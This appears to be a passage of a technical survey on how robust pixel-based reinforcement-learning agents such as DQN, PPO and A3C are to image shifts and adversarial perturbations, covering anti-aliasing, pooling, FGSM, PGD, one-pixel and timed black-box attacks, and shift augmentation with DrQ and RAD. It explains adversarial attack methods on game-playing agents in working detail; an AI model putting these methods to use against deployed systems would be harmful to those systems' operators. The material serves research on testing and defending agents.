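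The 2.8% is not an estimate for Atari, because a single mistimed jump ends the jumping game, whereas a Breakout paddle is wide enough to hit the ball even when it is a few pixels off. The six training versions also leave far more of the screen unexplored than millions of frames of Breakout, where the ball goes almost everywhere. Ezgi Korkmaz has since shifted the frames of trained Atari agents, in work on adversarial training. The researchers who ran the jumping test also found the same pattern with A2C, so memorising screen positions is not limited to Q-learning.

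### Blurring before downsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is a low-pass filter, which smooths out fine detail before samples are dropped. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) added one to image classifiers. Instead of using a convolution with stride 2, the network applies the convolution at every position, sets negative values to zero, blurs the result, and then keeps every second value. The blur is a weighted average of neighbouring values, with fixed weights such as 1, 2, 1 in each direction, so it adds no learned parameters.

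Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same label to two shifted copies of one image. For VGG, a convolutional classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset:

| Training | Consistency without blur | Consistency with the strongest blur |
|---|---|---|
| No shifted images | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| With shifted images | 96.6% | 98.8% |

Blurring alone did slightly better than training on shifted images alone, and the two together did best. However, the combination was slightly less accurate on randomly shifted images than shifted training without blur, at 93.2% against 93.8%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, blurring raised the consistency of the ResNet-50 network by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9. The strongest filter also reduced the network's average error on images with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions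 from 60.6% to 58.1%.

DQN would probably benefit less from blurring than VGG did on CIFAR-10. VGG's last feature map there was a single cell, so its fully connected layers had no location-specific weights. Biscione and Bowers tested a version of VGG on larger images, where the last map is 7 by 7 cells, the same as DQN's. They trained it on objects at the left edge of the picture and then moved the objects elsewhere. Blurring improved recognition of the moved objects only slightly, while averaging each feature over the whole map before the fully connected layers brought accuracy to 98%.

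The extra computation is another obstacle. The first layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, has a stride of 4, and Zhang applied only part of the remedy to it. Its filters still skip every second position before the blur, because applying them at every position would take too much computation. DQN's first layer has the same stride. Applying its filters at every position would produce 77 × 77 = 5,929 outputs per filter instead of 400, and the whole network would need about six times as much computation. That is still practical for such a small network.

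Blurring the input picture would take much less computation, but it could make a two-pixel ball hard to see. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) recommends blurring immediately before values are dropped, so that the filters can use the fine detail first. Another option is to reduce the stride, which *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) compared with blurring in a classifier with 84 by 84 images, the size DQN uses. A blur before the first layer raised accuracy from 75.27% to 76.96%, and removing that layer's stride of 2 instead raised it to 77.86%.

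### Averaging over locations in reinforcement learning

No published work seems to test whether blurring makes a trained Q-network tolerate shifts. The closest experiments in reinforcement learning address the location-specific weights instead. Global average pooling replaces each feature's map with its average, so the next layer receives one number per feature, regardless of where the feature occurred. In DQN, this would reduce that layer's input from 3,136 numbers to 64.

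In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents with and without pooling on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. They then took screens from Bigfish, in which the player is a fish among other fish, and moved all the fish together by up to 8 pixels in each direction over an unchanged background. The probabilities of the agent's actions changed substantially without pooling and much less with it. Pooling doesn't change how the network shrinks its picture, which is eightfold in each direction, like DQN, so the location-specific weights were probably the larger problem in this case. The test used trained agents, but only on single screens, and it didn't measure how many points the agents would lose after a shift.

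In the same study, pooling also raised DQN's scores on both training levels and new ones. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Rainbow scored higher on Atari with pooling, including when it used DeepMind's 2015 convolutional layers. These results are evidence that pooling makes learning more effective, which is robustness in the first of the three senses, but neither result involved shifted pictures.

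In the jumping game, Tachet des Combes and colleagues tried max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each area, and removing the fully connected layers, but neither helped on new versions. A likely reason is that the network still used strides. The aliasing they cause scrambles the fine detail needed to tell the right distance from one that is a pixel too long. In Mouton and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network with global average pooling and no strides never changed its prediction when the image moved within the frame.

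### When location should matter

An agent that ignored location completely would play most games badly. In Breakout, it should ignore a shift of the whole picture but not a shift of the ball alone, because it needs to know whether the ball is to the left or right of the paddle. Averaging over the whole feature map keeps that information only if an earlier feature has already compared the two positions. In DQN, each cell of the last map covers only 36 of the picture's 84 pixels in each direction, so no cell covers both the ball and the paddle when the ball is high above the paddle.

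Shifting the whole picture can change which action is correct if the game has a fixed edge that isn't drawn. Suppose a character dies on leaving the left side of the screen, and the background is plain black. When the character is 2 pixels from the edge, it should move right, but at 6 pixels it can safely step left to collect a coin. Shifting the first picture 4 pixels to the right and filling the gap with black can make it identical to the second. No network could choose correctly for both, and training on such shifts would push the Q-values of two different situations together. A visible wall avoids the problem because it moves with everything else, provided it stays in the frame.

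Trumpp and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. In Coinrun and Ninja, where the view follows the player, the network without pooling did better early in training, probably because the player always appears in the same place, which makes fixed positions informative. That advantage shrank with longer training on harder levels. Averaging over each quarter of the feature map separately, rather than over the whole map, kept some information about location. This scored between full pooling and no pooling in games where the player moves around the screen, and matched the network without pooling in games where the view follows the player.

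## Testing with the worst few pixels

The changes tested so far don't depend on the particular network, but an adversarial test looks for the change that harms one network most. The tester therefore needs either that network's weights or a way to send it images and read its outputs.

### Finding a harmful change from the gradient

Training works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, and then adjusts the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) leaves the weights alone and works out how a small change in each pixel would affect the error. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy developed it for image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues applied it to game-playing agents in 2017. For each observation x, the attack has four steps:

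1. Run the network and note its preferred action. Nobody has labelled the correct action, so the method assumes that a well-trained agent's own choice is right.
2. Define a loss J that grows as the network's preference for that action weakens.
3. Calculate the gradient of J with respect to each of the 28,224 inputs.
4. Raise every input with a positive gradient by ε, and lower every input with a negative gradient by ε.

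The change to the picture is therefore:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

DQN causes a problem at the second step. The loss compares probabilities, but DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, which amounts to a probability of 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. A tiny change to one pixel almost never alters which action is on top, so the loss stays flat and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues got around this by converting the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

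p(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(b)

If a game has two actions with Q-values of 1.00 and 0.98, a softmax gives them probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495. These probabilities respond to tiny changes in the picture, so the gradient of J = −log p(top action) shows which way to push each pixel. The softmax is used only to compute the attack. During play, the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

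With two actions, the gradient of this loss points in exactly the direction that closes the action gap. With more actions, the attack lowers the top action's value relative to all the others, weighted by their probabilities. Q-values in Atari games are often close together, which makes those weights nearly equal, so the attack does not focus on the second-best action. It also ignores how bad each alternative is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) describes a later variant that pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value.

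FGSM takes a single step, so it is fast but crude. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and bringing the picture back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps for most of their Atari tests and 50 to check their most robust agents, and the extra steps did no further damage. Testers can add steps in the same way to see whether a search was too weak.

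### Many small changes or a few large ones

The advantage of aligned changes over random ones is easier to judge with actual numbers. Suppose again that the difference between the top two Q-values depends equally on all 28,224 inputs. Every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each input by 0.001. If every change goes in the harmful direction, the output moves by:

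28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.28

If the directions are random, the typical effect is:

√28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0017

With an action gap of 0.02, the aligned change is 14 times as large as needed to switch the action, while the random change is less than a tenth of the needed size.

This is the l-infinity version of the attack. In the l1 version, the attacker can concentrate the same total change, about 28, on the inputs that matter most, turning each one fully black or white. When all the weights are the same size, the choice of inputs makes no difference. For example, 28 full changes at a weight of 0.01 also move the output by 0.28.

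Real networks have uneven weights. Suppose that 1% of the inputs, or 282 of them, have weights of 0.50, and that the rest have weights of about 0.005. The average size is still 0.01, so the l-infinity attack has the same effect as before. But the l1 attacker can now spend the whole budget on inputs with 50 times the average weight:

| Limit | Best change for a linear output | Effect, even weights | Effect, uneven weights |
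|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Move every input by ε | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| l2 | Move each input in proportion to its weight | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| l1 | Move the highest-weight inputs as far as they go | 0.28 | 14 |

The l1 figure somewhat overstates the attacker's power. A black pixel can't get any darker, so some of the most influential pixels may have no room to move in the harmful direction. The gradient is also a less reliable guide for the l1 attack than for the l-infinity attack, because a real network is only approximately linear near the original picture, and turning a pixel from black to white goes much further from that picture than a change of 0.001.

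### Four games and three algorithms

Huang and colleagues tested agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that also adjusts action probabilities in limited steps. All of them used the smaller network from DeepMind's 2013 paper.

All three algorithms were vulnerable on all four games. In many cases, an l-infinity change of 0.001 cut the average return by half or more. For the same ε, the l1 attack reduced returns the most, causing sharp drops by changing only a few pixels by large amounts. This is what the linear example predicts for uneven weights.

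Storing the image in 8 bits erases a change of 0.001, so an attacker could not introduce one by tampering with a screen or camera. They would have to alter the numbers after preprocessing and before they reach the network, and anyone with that access could probably do worse things more easily. The result shows that the agent's choices can depend on differences too small for the image format to store, but it is weaker evidence of a practical threat.

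Rounding is not much of a defence, though, because a change of one full grey level survives it. In the linear example, an aligned change of that size in every input would move the output by 1.1, about four times as much as before.

The sample was small. For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five networks, kept up to three of those that scored within 80% of the best, and averaged each result over ten games. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one network that met the threshold.

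### Searching with queries alone

The attacker in Qu and colleagues' experiments doesn't know the weights and can't calculate a gradient. They can only submit a picture and read the network's output for each action. The search looks for a pixel position and a new grey value that make this quantity positive:

D = (highest probability among the other actions) − (probability of the original action)

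For DQN, these are again softmax probabilities. A positive D means that the agent's action has changed, so the search can stop.

The search method is a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten random candidates, keeps the best fifth, and combines and randomly alters candidates to produce the next ten. It stops searching a frame after 400 queries. Since DQN makes 15 decisions a second at normal game speed, a full search on every decision would take 6,000 queries a second, which is easy only if the game is paused during each search.

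The researchers attacked agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR (a relative of A2C with a different update rule) on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. In Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked frame reduced the return by more than half for all four algorithms. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced DQN's return from about 10,000 to 0. Changing four or fewer pixels ruined the performance of most agents on most games.

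These changes affect few pixels, but each pixel could take any value from 0 to 255, so the l-infinity size could be the maximum possible. The altered picture consists of ordinary 8-bit values, so the change survives storage, unlike Huang and colleagues' change of 0.001. The two results are hard to rank by severity because Huang and colleagues' change is invisible but requires access to the numbers inside the system, while changing a few pixels leaves a visible dot.

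A single bright pixel can also look like a game object, such as the ball in Breakout, so some one-pixel failures may be closer to showing the agent a second ball than to adding meaningless noise. A tester can partly check this by placing the same number of pixels, with the same grey values, in random positions. If these do nearly as much damage, the agent has a general problem with stray dots, and searching for the worst positions has added little.

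### A few frames at the right moment

The attacker doesn't have to alter every frame. Qu and colleagues attacked only when the agent seemed confident, which they measured by the entropy of its action probabilities, scaled so that 1 means all actions are equally likely. In Pong the entropy is near 1 while the ball is far away and falls when the ball comes close to the paddle, when a wrong move matters much more.

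With this timing, changing one pixel in each of about six frames, out of an average of 535, reduced DQN's return on Breakout from 224 to 13.7, a retained score of 6%. Breakout gives the player five lives, so six frames is little more than one mistake per life. Counting changed actions would not reveal the damage, because the agent could choose the same action on 99% of frames and still lose nearly all its points.

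Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found the same effect of timing in an A3C agent playing Pong. They attacked only when the agent's estimate of future reward was above a threshold, which meant that it was close to scoring. This took about 120 altered frames per game. Altering every tenth frame took about 125 and did much less damage. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019), which includes attacks on DQN in Pong and Space Invaders, explains that an agent is harder to defeat while it is far from any hazard.

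### Random noise of a similar size

Kos and Song compared FGSM with random noise on the same Pong agent, whose input was a single frame of 42 by 42 pixels. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference to the score, while noise of up to 0.05 severely reduced it. FGSM succeeded at 0.001, a fiftieth of the size of the harmful noise.

The true difference may be even larger. Their noise was always positive, between 0 and the chosen maximum, so it also brightened the whole picture, by 0.025 on average at the higher setting. Tow and colleagues found with DQN on Breakout that a change in brightness alone can disable a pixel-based agent, so noise that both raised and lowered pixel values might have done less harm.

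PPO agents show a similar contrast between random and worst-case changes. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) tested ordinary PPO agents on the Atari games Boxing and Space Invaders. The agents resisted random perturbations, but adversarial perturbations almost disabled them.

Kos and Song also mapped how the A3C network's preferred action changed as they altered one Pong screen in two directions, the adversarial one and a random one at right angles to it. The map was a patchwork of small regions, even after they merged actions that have the same effect on the paddle. The damage may therefore not grow steadily with the size of the change, because a larger change can land in a region where the agent prefers the original action again. A tester should try several sizes up to the limit, not only the largest.

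### Harmful changes that work elsewhere

An attacker often doesn't need to calculate a new perturbation for every frame. Kos and Song calculated one every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between, which was as effective as calculating one for every frame. Qu and colleagues started each search from the pixel that had worked on the previously attacked frame. This made the search much faster, and sometimes the old pixel worked again without further searching.

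Huang and colleagues also tested whether perturbations carry over between networks. They computed the attack on one agent and applied it to another trained on the same game. The attack was weaker than one computed from the target's own weights, and even weaker when the two agents were trained with different algorithms, but it still reduced the return significantly on most games. The l1 attacks lost little strength when transferred between algorithms. That makes sense if they add something that matters in the game, like the fake ball in Pong, since any Pong agent has to respond to balls.

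Perturbations computed on one agent don't always work on another. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked a DQN on Pong with FGSM perturbations from a substitute agent, and the DQN's score fell only from 19.8 to 18.4. FGSM perturbations computed with the DQN's own weights reduced it to −20.3. An agent that resists perturbations from a substitute may therefore have no resistance to an attacker who knows its weights.

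Korkmaz took one random screen, found a small change that altered the agent's action, and added that same change to every observation in a new episode. In some tests, the change came from an agent playing a different game. The agents were double DQNs, a variant that reduces overestimation of action values, and their replay memory favoured steps with large errors. As a control, Korkmaz used Gaussian noise with the same l2 norm, which was small enough to have little effect.

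In the table, 0 means that the agent's score did not drop, and 1 means that it scored as badly as if it had taken the worst possible action every time. The search method used to get these numbers favours changes to few pixels.

| Game | New pattern for each screen | One pattern, same game | One pattern, another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
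| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

One fixed pattern often did more damage than calculating a new pattern for each screen, which uses more information. In JamesBond, the new patterns pushed the agent towards a different wrong action each time, while the fixed pattern kept pushing it towards the same one, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed decisions went to a single action, and the agent got stuck. An attack that changes the most actions therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the return the most.

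How well a pattern carries over to another game depends heavily on how the attacker finds it. With Carlini and Wagner's method, which looks for the smallest l2 change, patterns from another game scored 0.92 on RoadRunner and 0.97 on Pong. But on BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot they scored between 0.02 and 0.04, no better than noise.

Korkmaz concludes that the agents rely on fragile visual features that different Atari games have in common. But the agents also share an image format and similar convolutional networks, which might make them sensitive to similar patterns whatever the game. The noise control doesn't show which explanation is right, because Gaussian noise spreads over the whole picture while the harmful patterns concentrate on fewer pixels. A closer control would keep the pattern's pixel changes but scramble their positions.

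### Is DQN more fragile than other algorithms?

Huang and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable than A3C and TRPO, especially to l-infinity changes on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One plausible reason is that DQN takes only the action with the highest Q-value. If an attack reduces the probability of a good action from 90% to 40%, an agent that samples its actions will still take it 40% of the time, whereas a DQN never takes a good action once another has a higher Q-value.

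Qu and colleagues' results are mixed. On Breakout, DQN collapsed with six altered frames, while they report a significant decline for PPO with 27. They don't report a six-frame result for PPO, so this isn't a direct comparison. On Space Invaders, A2C started with a higher return than DQN, but its return fell faster as the number of altered pixels grew.

On Pong and Seaquest, PPO seemed more sensitive than DQN as the attacker raised the entropy threshold to attack more frames. DQN's return held up until the threshold was close to 1. But the researchers suspect that this difference comes from how they chose the frames. DQN's Q-values are estimates of reward, not probabilities, so applying a softmax to them can give high entropy even when one action is clearly preferred. The same threshold then selects far fewer frames for DQN than for PPO. A fair comparison would alter the same number of frames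 for each algorithm.

The most direct recent comparison comes from He and colleagues, who ran the same attacks on DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO with the same small network. AAT is their own attack, which aims at the return over the whole episode. On Breakout, the average scores were:

| Algorithm | Unaltered | FGSM | Retained | AAT | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 355.8 | 34.3 | 9.6% | 6.6 | 1.8% |
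| A3C | 384.5 | 35.5 | 9.2% | 8.2 | 2.1% |
| TRPO | 415.6 | 34.6 | 8.3% | 6.0 | 1.4% |
| PPO | 426.6 | 40.6 | 9.5% | 6.9 | 1.6% |

The four algorithms show almost no difference here, but He and colleagues set an l2 limit of 1.5, which allowed much larger changes than Huang and colleagues used. On a 0-to-1 scale, that limit equals a change of about 0.009 in every input, nine times the 0.001 that was enough to halve many scores in 2017. An attack strong enough to ruin every agent can't show which one would have failed first. DQN may well fail before the others under very small changes, even though all four fail under moderate ones.

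The algorithms that learn action probabilities also differ from one another in robustness. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) compared pretrained A2C and PPO agents on Atari under FGSM. A2C was generally more robust, except on Pong, although PPO scored higher on unaltered screens. The comparison didn't include DQN.

The ranking of algorithms by robustness can even change with the attack. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested DQN, PPO and SAC on two tasks whose inputs are short lists of numbers instead of pixels. On LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, DQN kept less of its unattacked return than SAC under FGSM (79% against 97%) but more under PGD (85% against 59%), averaged over several attack strengths. On the other task, driving, none of the attacks reduced DQN's return by more than about 3%.

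Surprisingly, PGD did less harm to DQN than FGSM did, even though PGD searches more thoroughly. Both methods try to increase the loss on the current observation, but a larger loss now doesn't always mean a lower return by the end of the episode. To rank algorithms, a tester should run several attacks at several strengths and compare each agent's lowest return. On the evidence so far, replacing DQN with PPO or A3C would not solve the problem of worst-case pixels.

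### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

FGSM bases each perturbation only on the current decision. Newer attacks are trained to find the changes that do the most harm over a whole episode. For their attack AAT, He and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 recorded sequences of attacked play, so that each perturbation takes the earlier ones into account. Once trained, the network produces a perturbation for a Breakout screen in 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 8.4 for their version of FGSM, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle.

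The learned attack has its clearest advantage when the attacker doesn't know the weights. In that case it reduced DQN's Breakout score from 355.8 to 28.3, while FGSM reduced it only to 118.3. When the attacker knows the weights, an attack called TSGE did about as well as AAT against DQN, with a score of 6.4 compared with 6.6 for AAT.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also uses learned attackers. It trains separate DQNs to attack the agent, then freezes them for evaluation. The attackers must still stay within a fixed distance of the true observation, and the experiments don't include Atari.

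Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that such distance limits are too restrictive, because attacks within them can hardly change what an image means, even when the limit is fairly large. Their attack uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The model learns from ordinary play what the next screen could plausibly look like, and the attack steers it towards screens that make the agent choose a bad action. When every frame was replaced this way, DQN's score fell from 21 to −21 on Pong and from 34.1 to 1.2 on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road.

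Their criticism fits l-infinity attacks better than l1 attacks, since Huang and colleagues' l1 attack on Pong had already drawn a fake ball in 2017. A very low score also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is brittle, because the attack may have removed information the agent needed. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the attack removes a pedestrian from the camera image of a self-driving car in a simulator. Driving on is the right decision given that image, and a human driver who saw nothing else would do the same. To resist the attack, the agent would have to notice that the image doesn't fit with what came before, or use another sensor.

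## Adding random shifts to Q-learning

Shifting each training image by a few pixels is one of the mildest forms of image augmentation. In the jumping game, training on randomly shifted screens had already taught a double DQN to clear almost every obstacle in new positions. In 2020, two research groups independently made small random shifts a standard part of reinforcement learning from pixels. They mainly wanted agents to play well after less experience, so most of their evidence concerns how fast agents learn rather than how well they cope with altered images.

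### The procedure

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, introduced DrQ (data-regularized Q), which works with algorithms that learn Q-values from a replay memory. With a DQN, it goes like this:

1. The agent plays on unaltered pictures and stores each step (s, a, r, s′) unaltered in the replay memory.
2. Training draws a random batch of steps from the memory.
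3. It pads each 84 by 84 picture in s by 4 pixels on every side, repeating the pixels at the edge. The result is 92 by 92.
4. It cuts an 84 by 84 window out of the padded picture at a random position. There are 92 − 84 + 1 = 9 possible positions in each direction, so 81 in total.
5. It does the same to s′, with a separate random position.
6. It computes the target from the shifted s′ and the loss from the shifted s, keeping the recorded action and reward.

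The replay memory stores the original frames, so a step gets a new random shift each time it is sampled for training. All the frames in one stack must shift by the same amount, as in *CURL* (2020), an earlier method that used random crops. Otherwise the network would have the same problem as Tow and colleagues' agent whose game screen jumped on every frame.

Only one of the 81 possible shifts leaves the picture in place, yet the agent always plays on unshifted pictures. This mismatch does no harm because the unshifted picture is in the middle of the range of shifts the network trains on, whereas the Breakout agent trained on blurred pictures had no such range.

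### The invariance condition and the two averages

Shifting a picture while keeping its action and reward makes sense only if the shift doesn't change what the actions are worth. Kostrikov and colleagues write this condition as:

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every state s, action a and shift ν

Here f shifts the picture by an amount ν. The condition concerns the true values in the game, so a programmer has to judge whether it holds before training starts. It fails, for example, near a deadly edge that the game doesn't draw.

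If the condition does hold, several shifted copies of one state provide several estimates of the same number, and averaging them reduces the noise. DrQ can average in two places. The first is the target, over K shifted copies of the next state:

y = r + γ × (1/K) Σₖ maxₐ′ Q(f(s′, ν′ₖ), a′)

The second is the loss, over M shifted copies of the current state:

L = (1/M) Σₘ (Q(f(s, νₘ), a) − y)²

Kostrikov and colleagues give the target for algorithms in which a separate policy network supplies the next action. A DQN's target instead uses the maximum Q-value over all possible next actions.

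Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and K and M are both 2. The network estimates the value of the best next action as 2.00 in one shifted copy of the next state and 2.10 in the other, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.05 = 3.03. For the action the agent took, the network estimates 2.50 in one shifted copy of the current state and 2.70 in the other. The errors are 0.53 and 0.33, and the average of their squares is 0.19. Training pulls both estimates up towards 3.03, which also brings them closer to each other, although the loss doesn't compare them directly.

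Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies with the shift. If the network overestimates the next state's value by 0.5 for every shift, the average is still 0.5 too high.

With K and M both set to 1, DrQ trains on shifted images without averaging. Kostrikov and colleagues used this version on Atari, so their Atari results don't show whether averaging helps. For SAC on the DeepMind Control Suite, they used K = M = 2. In their SAC experiments, each kind of averaging improved learning further, and larger values of K and M generally helped more, especially on harder tasks.

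Random shifts of −4 to +4 pixels along each axis happen to cover all 64 alignments between the picture and DQN's network, which has a total stride of 8. A DQN trained this way is therefore trained on every pattern of aliasing that a whole-picture shift can cause. The shifts vary the input to the location-specific weights much less, because a 4-pixel movement shifts an object's response by at most about one cell in the 7 by 7 map. The trained network should tolerate displacements of up to 4 pixels but may not tolerate larger ones.

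### Random crops

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the other method from 2020, RAD, with SAC and PPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*. RAD replaces the images in each training batch with augmented ones and leaves the algorithm unchanged. It doesn't average over augmented copies, so DrQ with K = M = 1 is the same method apart from its settings and choice of augmentation.

RAD renders the game at 100 by 100 pixels and cuts out a random 84 by 84 window, which has 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions. Each crop discards 29% of the picture, while DrQ's shift discards at most about 9%. RAD's crop is therefore more likely than DrQ's shift to cut off a paddle or an approaching enemy and break the invariance condition.

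To find out why crops helped, Laskin and colleagues tested their two effects separately: hiding the border and moving the picture. One version blacked out the border that a crop would remove and left the rest in place. The other placed the whole picture at a random position in a slightly larger black frame. Most of the gain came from the movement, and hiding the border had little effect. On the Cartpole and Cheetah tasks, a frame just 2 pixels larger than the picture, which allows only nine positions, was enough for a large improvement over SAC without augmentation.

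They also tried six augmentations, alone and in pairs, on Walker Walk, a task where a two-legged figure has to walk. Random crop alone worked best by a wide margin. Similarly, Kostrikov and colleagues found that shifts worked better than flips, small rotations, blanked-out patches and changes in intensity.

### A loss that compares the Q-values directly

DrQ trains only the Q-value of the action the agent took, because that is the only action with a recorded reward. For every other action, it relies on the network to generalize. Lerman and Bi (2025), in *rQdia*, add a second loss that compares the original and shifted pictures for many actions at once. For a game with n actions, it is:

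L = (1/n) Σᵢ (Q(s, aᵢ) − Q(f(s), aᵢ))²

This term needs no rewards, so it can cover all the actions. But it can't work alone, because a network that gave every action in every state a value of 0 would satisfy it perfectly. Lerman and Bi therefore add it to the ordinary Q-learning loss.

This looks closer to what a robust DQN needs, because the agent's choice depends on all the Q-values. But the loss measures the size of the differences and ignores the ranking, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the agent will act the same way on shifted pictures. For example, if the two actions have Q-values of 1.00 and 0.98, a shift that raises both by 0.50 gives a loss of 0.25 without changing the agent's action, while a shift that swaps them changes the action but gives a loss of only 0.0004.

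Lerman and Bi report that their loss improved a data-efficient version of Rainbow on 18 of 26 Atari games, and DrQ on 9 of 12 continuous-control tests. The Atari figures deserve little weight. They are the best scores over only three random seeds, and two of the paper's tables list identical per-game scores under different method names, so it is unclear which version of the loss produced them. The loss is easy to add to a DQN and worth trying, but it needs a proper test.

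### Gains on the DeepMind Control Suite

Data augmentation greatly improves SAC's returns on simulated physical tasks. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, over ten random seeds after 100,000 simulator steps. Laskin and colleagues randomly moved the image within a larger frame for every task except Walker Walk, where they used crops. The last column is for SAC agents that receive joint positions and speeds instead of images.

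| Task | SAC, unaltered pictures | RAD | DrQ | SAC, no pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 224 | 856 | 901 | 811 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 200 | 828 | 759 | 835 |
| Reacher Easy | 136 | 826 | 601 | 746 |
| Cheetah Run | 130 | 447 | 344 | 616 |
| Walker Walk | 127 | 504 | 612 | 891 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 97 | 840 | 913 | 746 |
| Average | 152 | 717 | 688 | 774 |

All columns except DrQ's come from Laskin and colleagues, because DrQ's main results don't include a score for SAC on unaltered images. The fairest comparison is between the first two columns, where the average rises almost fivefold.

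After 500,000 steps, the average score was 218 without augmentation and 898 with RAD. On Walker Walk, the score without augmentation fell from 127 to 42 with more training, while RAD's rose to 918. Augmentation did more than speed up learning on this task, because SAC without it failed to learn at all in the time available.

### Gains on Atari 100k

The Atari 100k benchmark is closer to the original DQN. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, which amounts to about two hours of play, or a five-hundredth of the 200 million frames in the usual Atari benchmark. Researchers convert each score into a human-normalised score:

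(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A result of 0 means that the agent does no better than random play, and 1 means that it matches an average human player.

Kostrikov and colleagues started from a DQN with the convolutional layers of DeepMind's 2015 network and a few later improvements, including double Q-learning and targets that add up ten steps of reward instead of one. Over five random seeds, augmentation raised the median human-normalised score across the games from 0.058 to 0.268. Some individual games:

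| Game | Random play | DQN | DQN with DrQ | Human | Normalised, without and with DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.3 | 16.1 | 30.5 | 0.19, 0.50 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −19.4 | −8.5 | 14.6 | 0.04, 0.35 |
| Road Runner | 11.5 | 1,491.9 | 8,895.1 | 7,845.0 | 0.19, 1.13 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 240.1 | 301.2 | 42,054.7 | 0.004, 0.006 |
| Assault | 222.4 | 589.5 | 452.4 | 742.0 | 0.71, 0.44 |
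| Private Eye | 24.9 | 351.3 | −13.6 | 69,571.3 | 0.005, −0.001 |

The score rose in 24 of the 26 games and fell in the other two, Assault and Private Eye. This is very unlikely to be luck. If augmentation made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, 24 or more would rise about once in 190,000 tries.

The list of settings for the Atari runs, however, includes both random shifts and intensity changes, which multiply the whole picture by a random number close to 1. Kostrikov and colleagues published no Atari run with only one of the two, so the rise from 0.058 to 0.268 can be attributed only to the combination.

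The intensity changes differ from the brightness changes that disabled DQN on Breakout. Tow and colleagues added 0.1 to every value, which turned the black background grey. The intensity changes multiply the values instead, which leaves black pixels black, so the network would still never see a grey background in training.

These agents also play poorly, scoring 16.1 points in Breakout compared with 284 for Tow and colleagues' ordinary agent. A gain after two hours of play may not carry over to a fully trained DQN.

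### Re-evaluation with 100 runs

Researchers normally did five runs per game on Atari 100k, and sometimes only three. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues checked whether that is enough in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five published methods, including DrQ, 100 times on each game, then drew small random sets from those runs to see how much a typical paper's result depends on chance.

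The median score depends heavily on chance. The medians in the original publications were often far above or below the method's expected median, and 95% confidence intervals stayed wide even with 50 runs. One reason is that the median of 26 games depends on the scores of only the two middle games. The median from a few runs is also biased. For SPR, a method that also trains the network to predict its own future features, the expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, while SPR's average lead over DrQ was only 0.08.

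The researchers recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 5 runs on each of 26 games, the average uses about 65 scores, so a single lucky game matters much less.

DrQ's code also used non-standard settings for random moves when testing the agents to produce its scores, so Agarwal and colleagues re-ran it with the standard ones.

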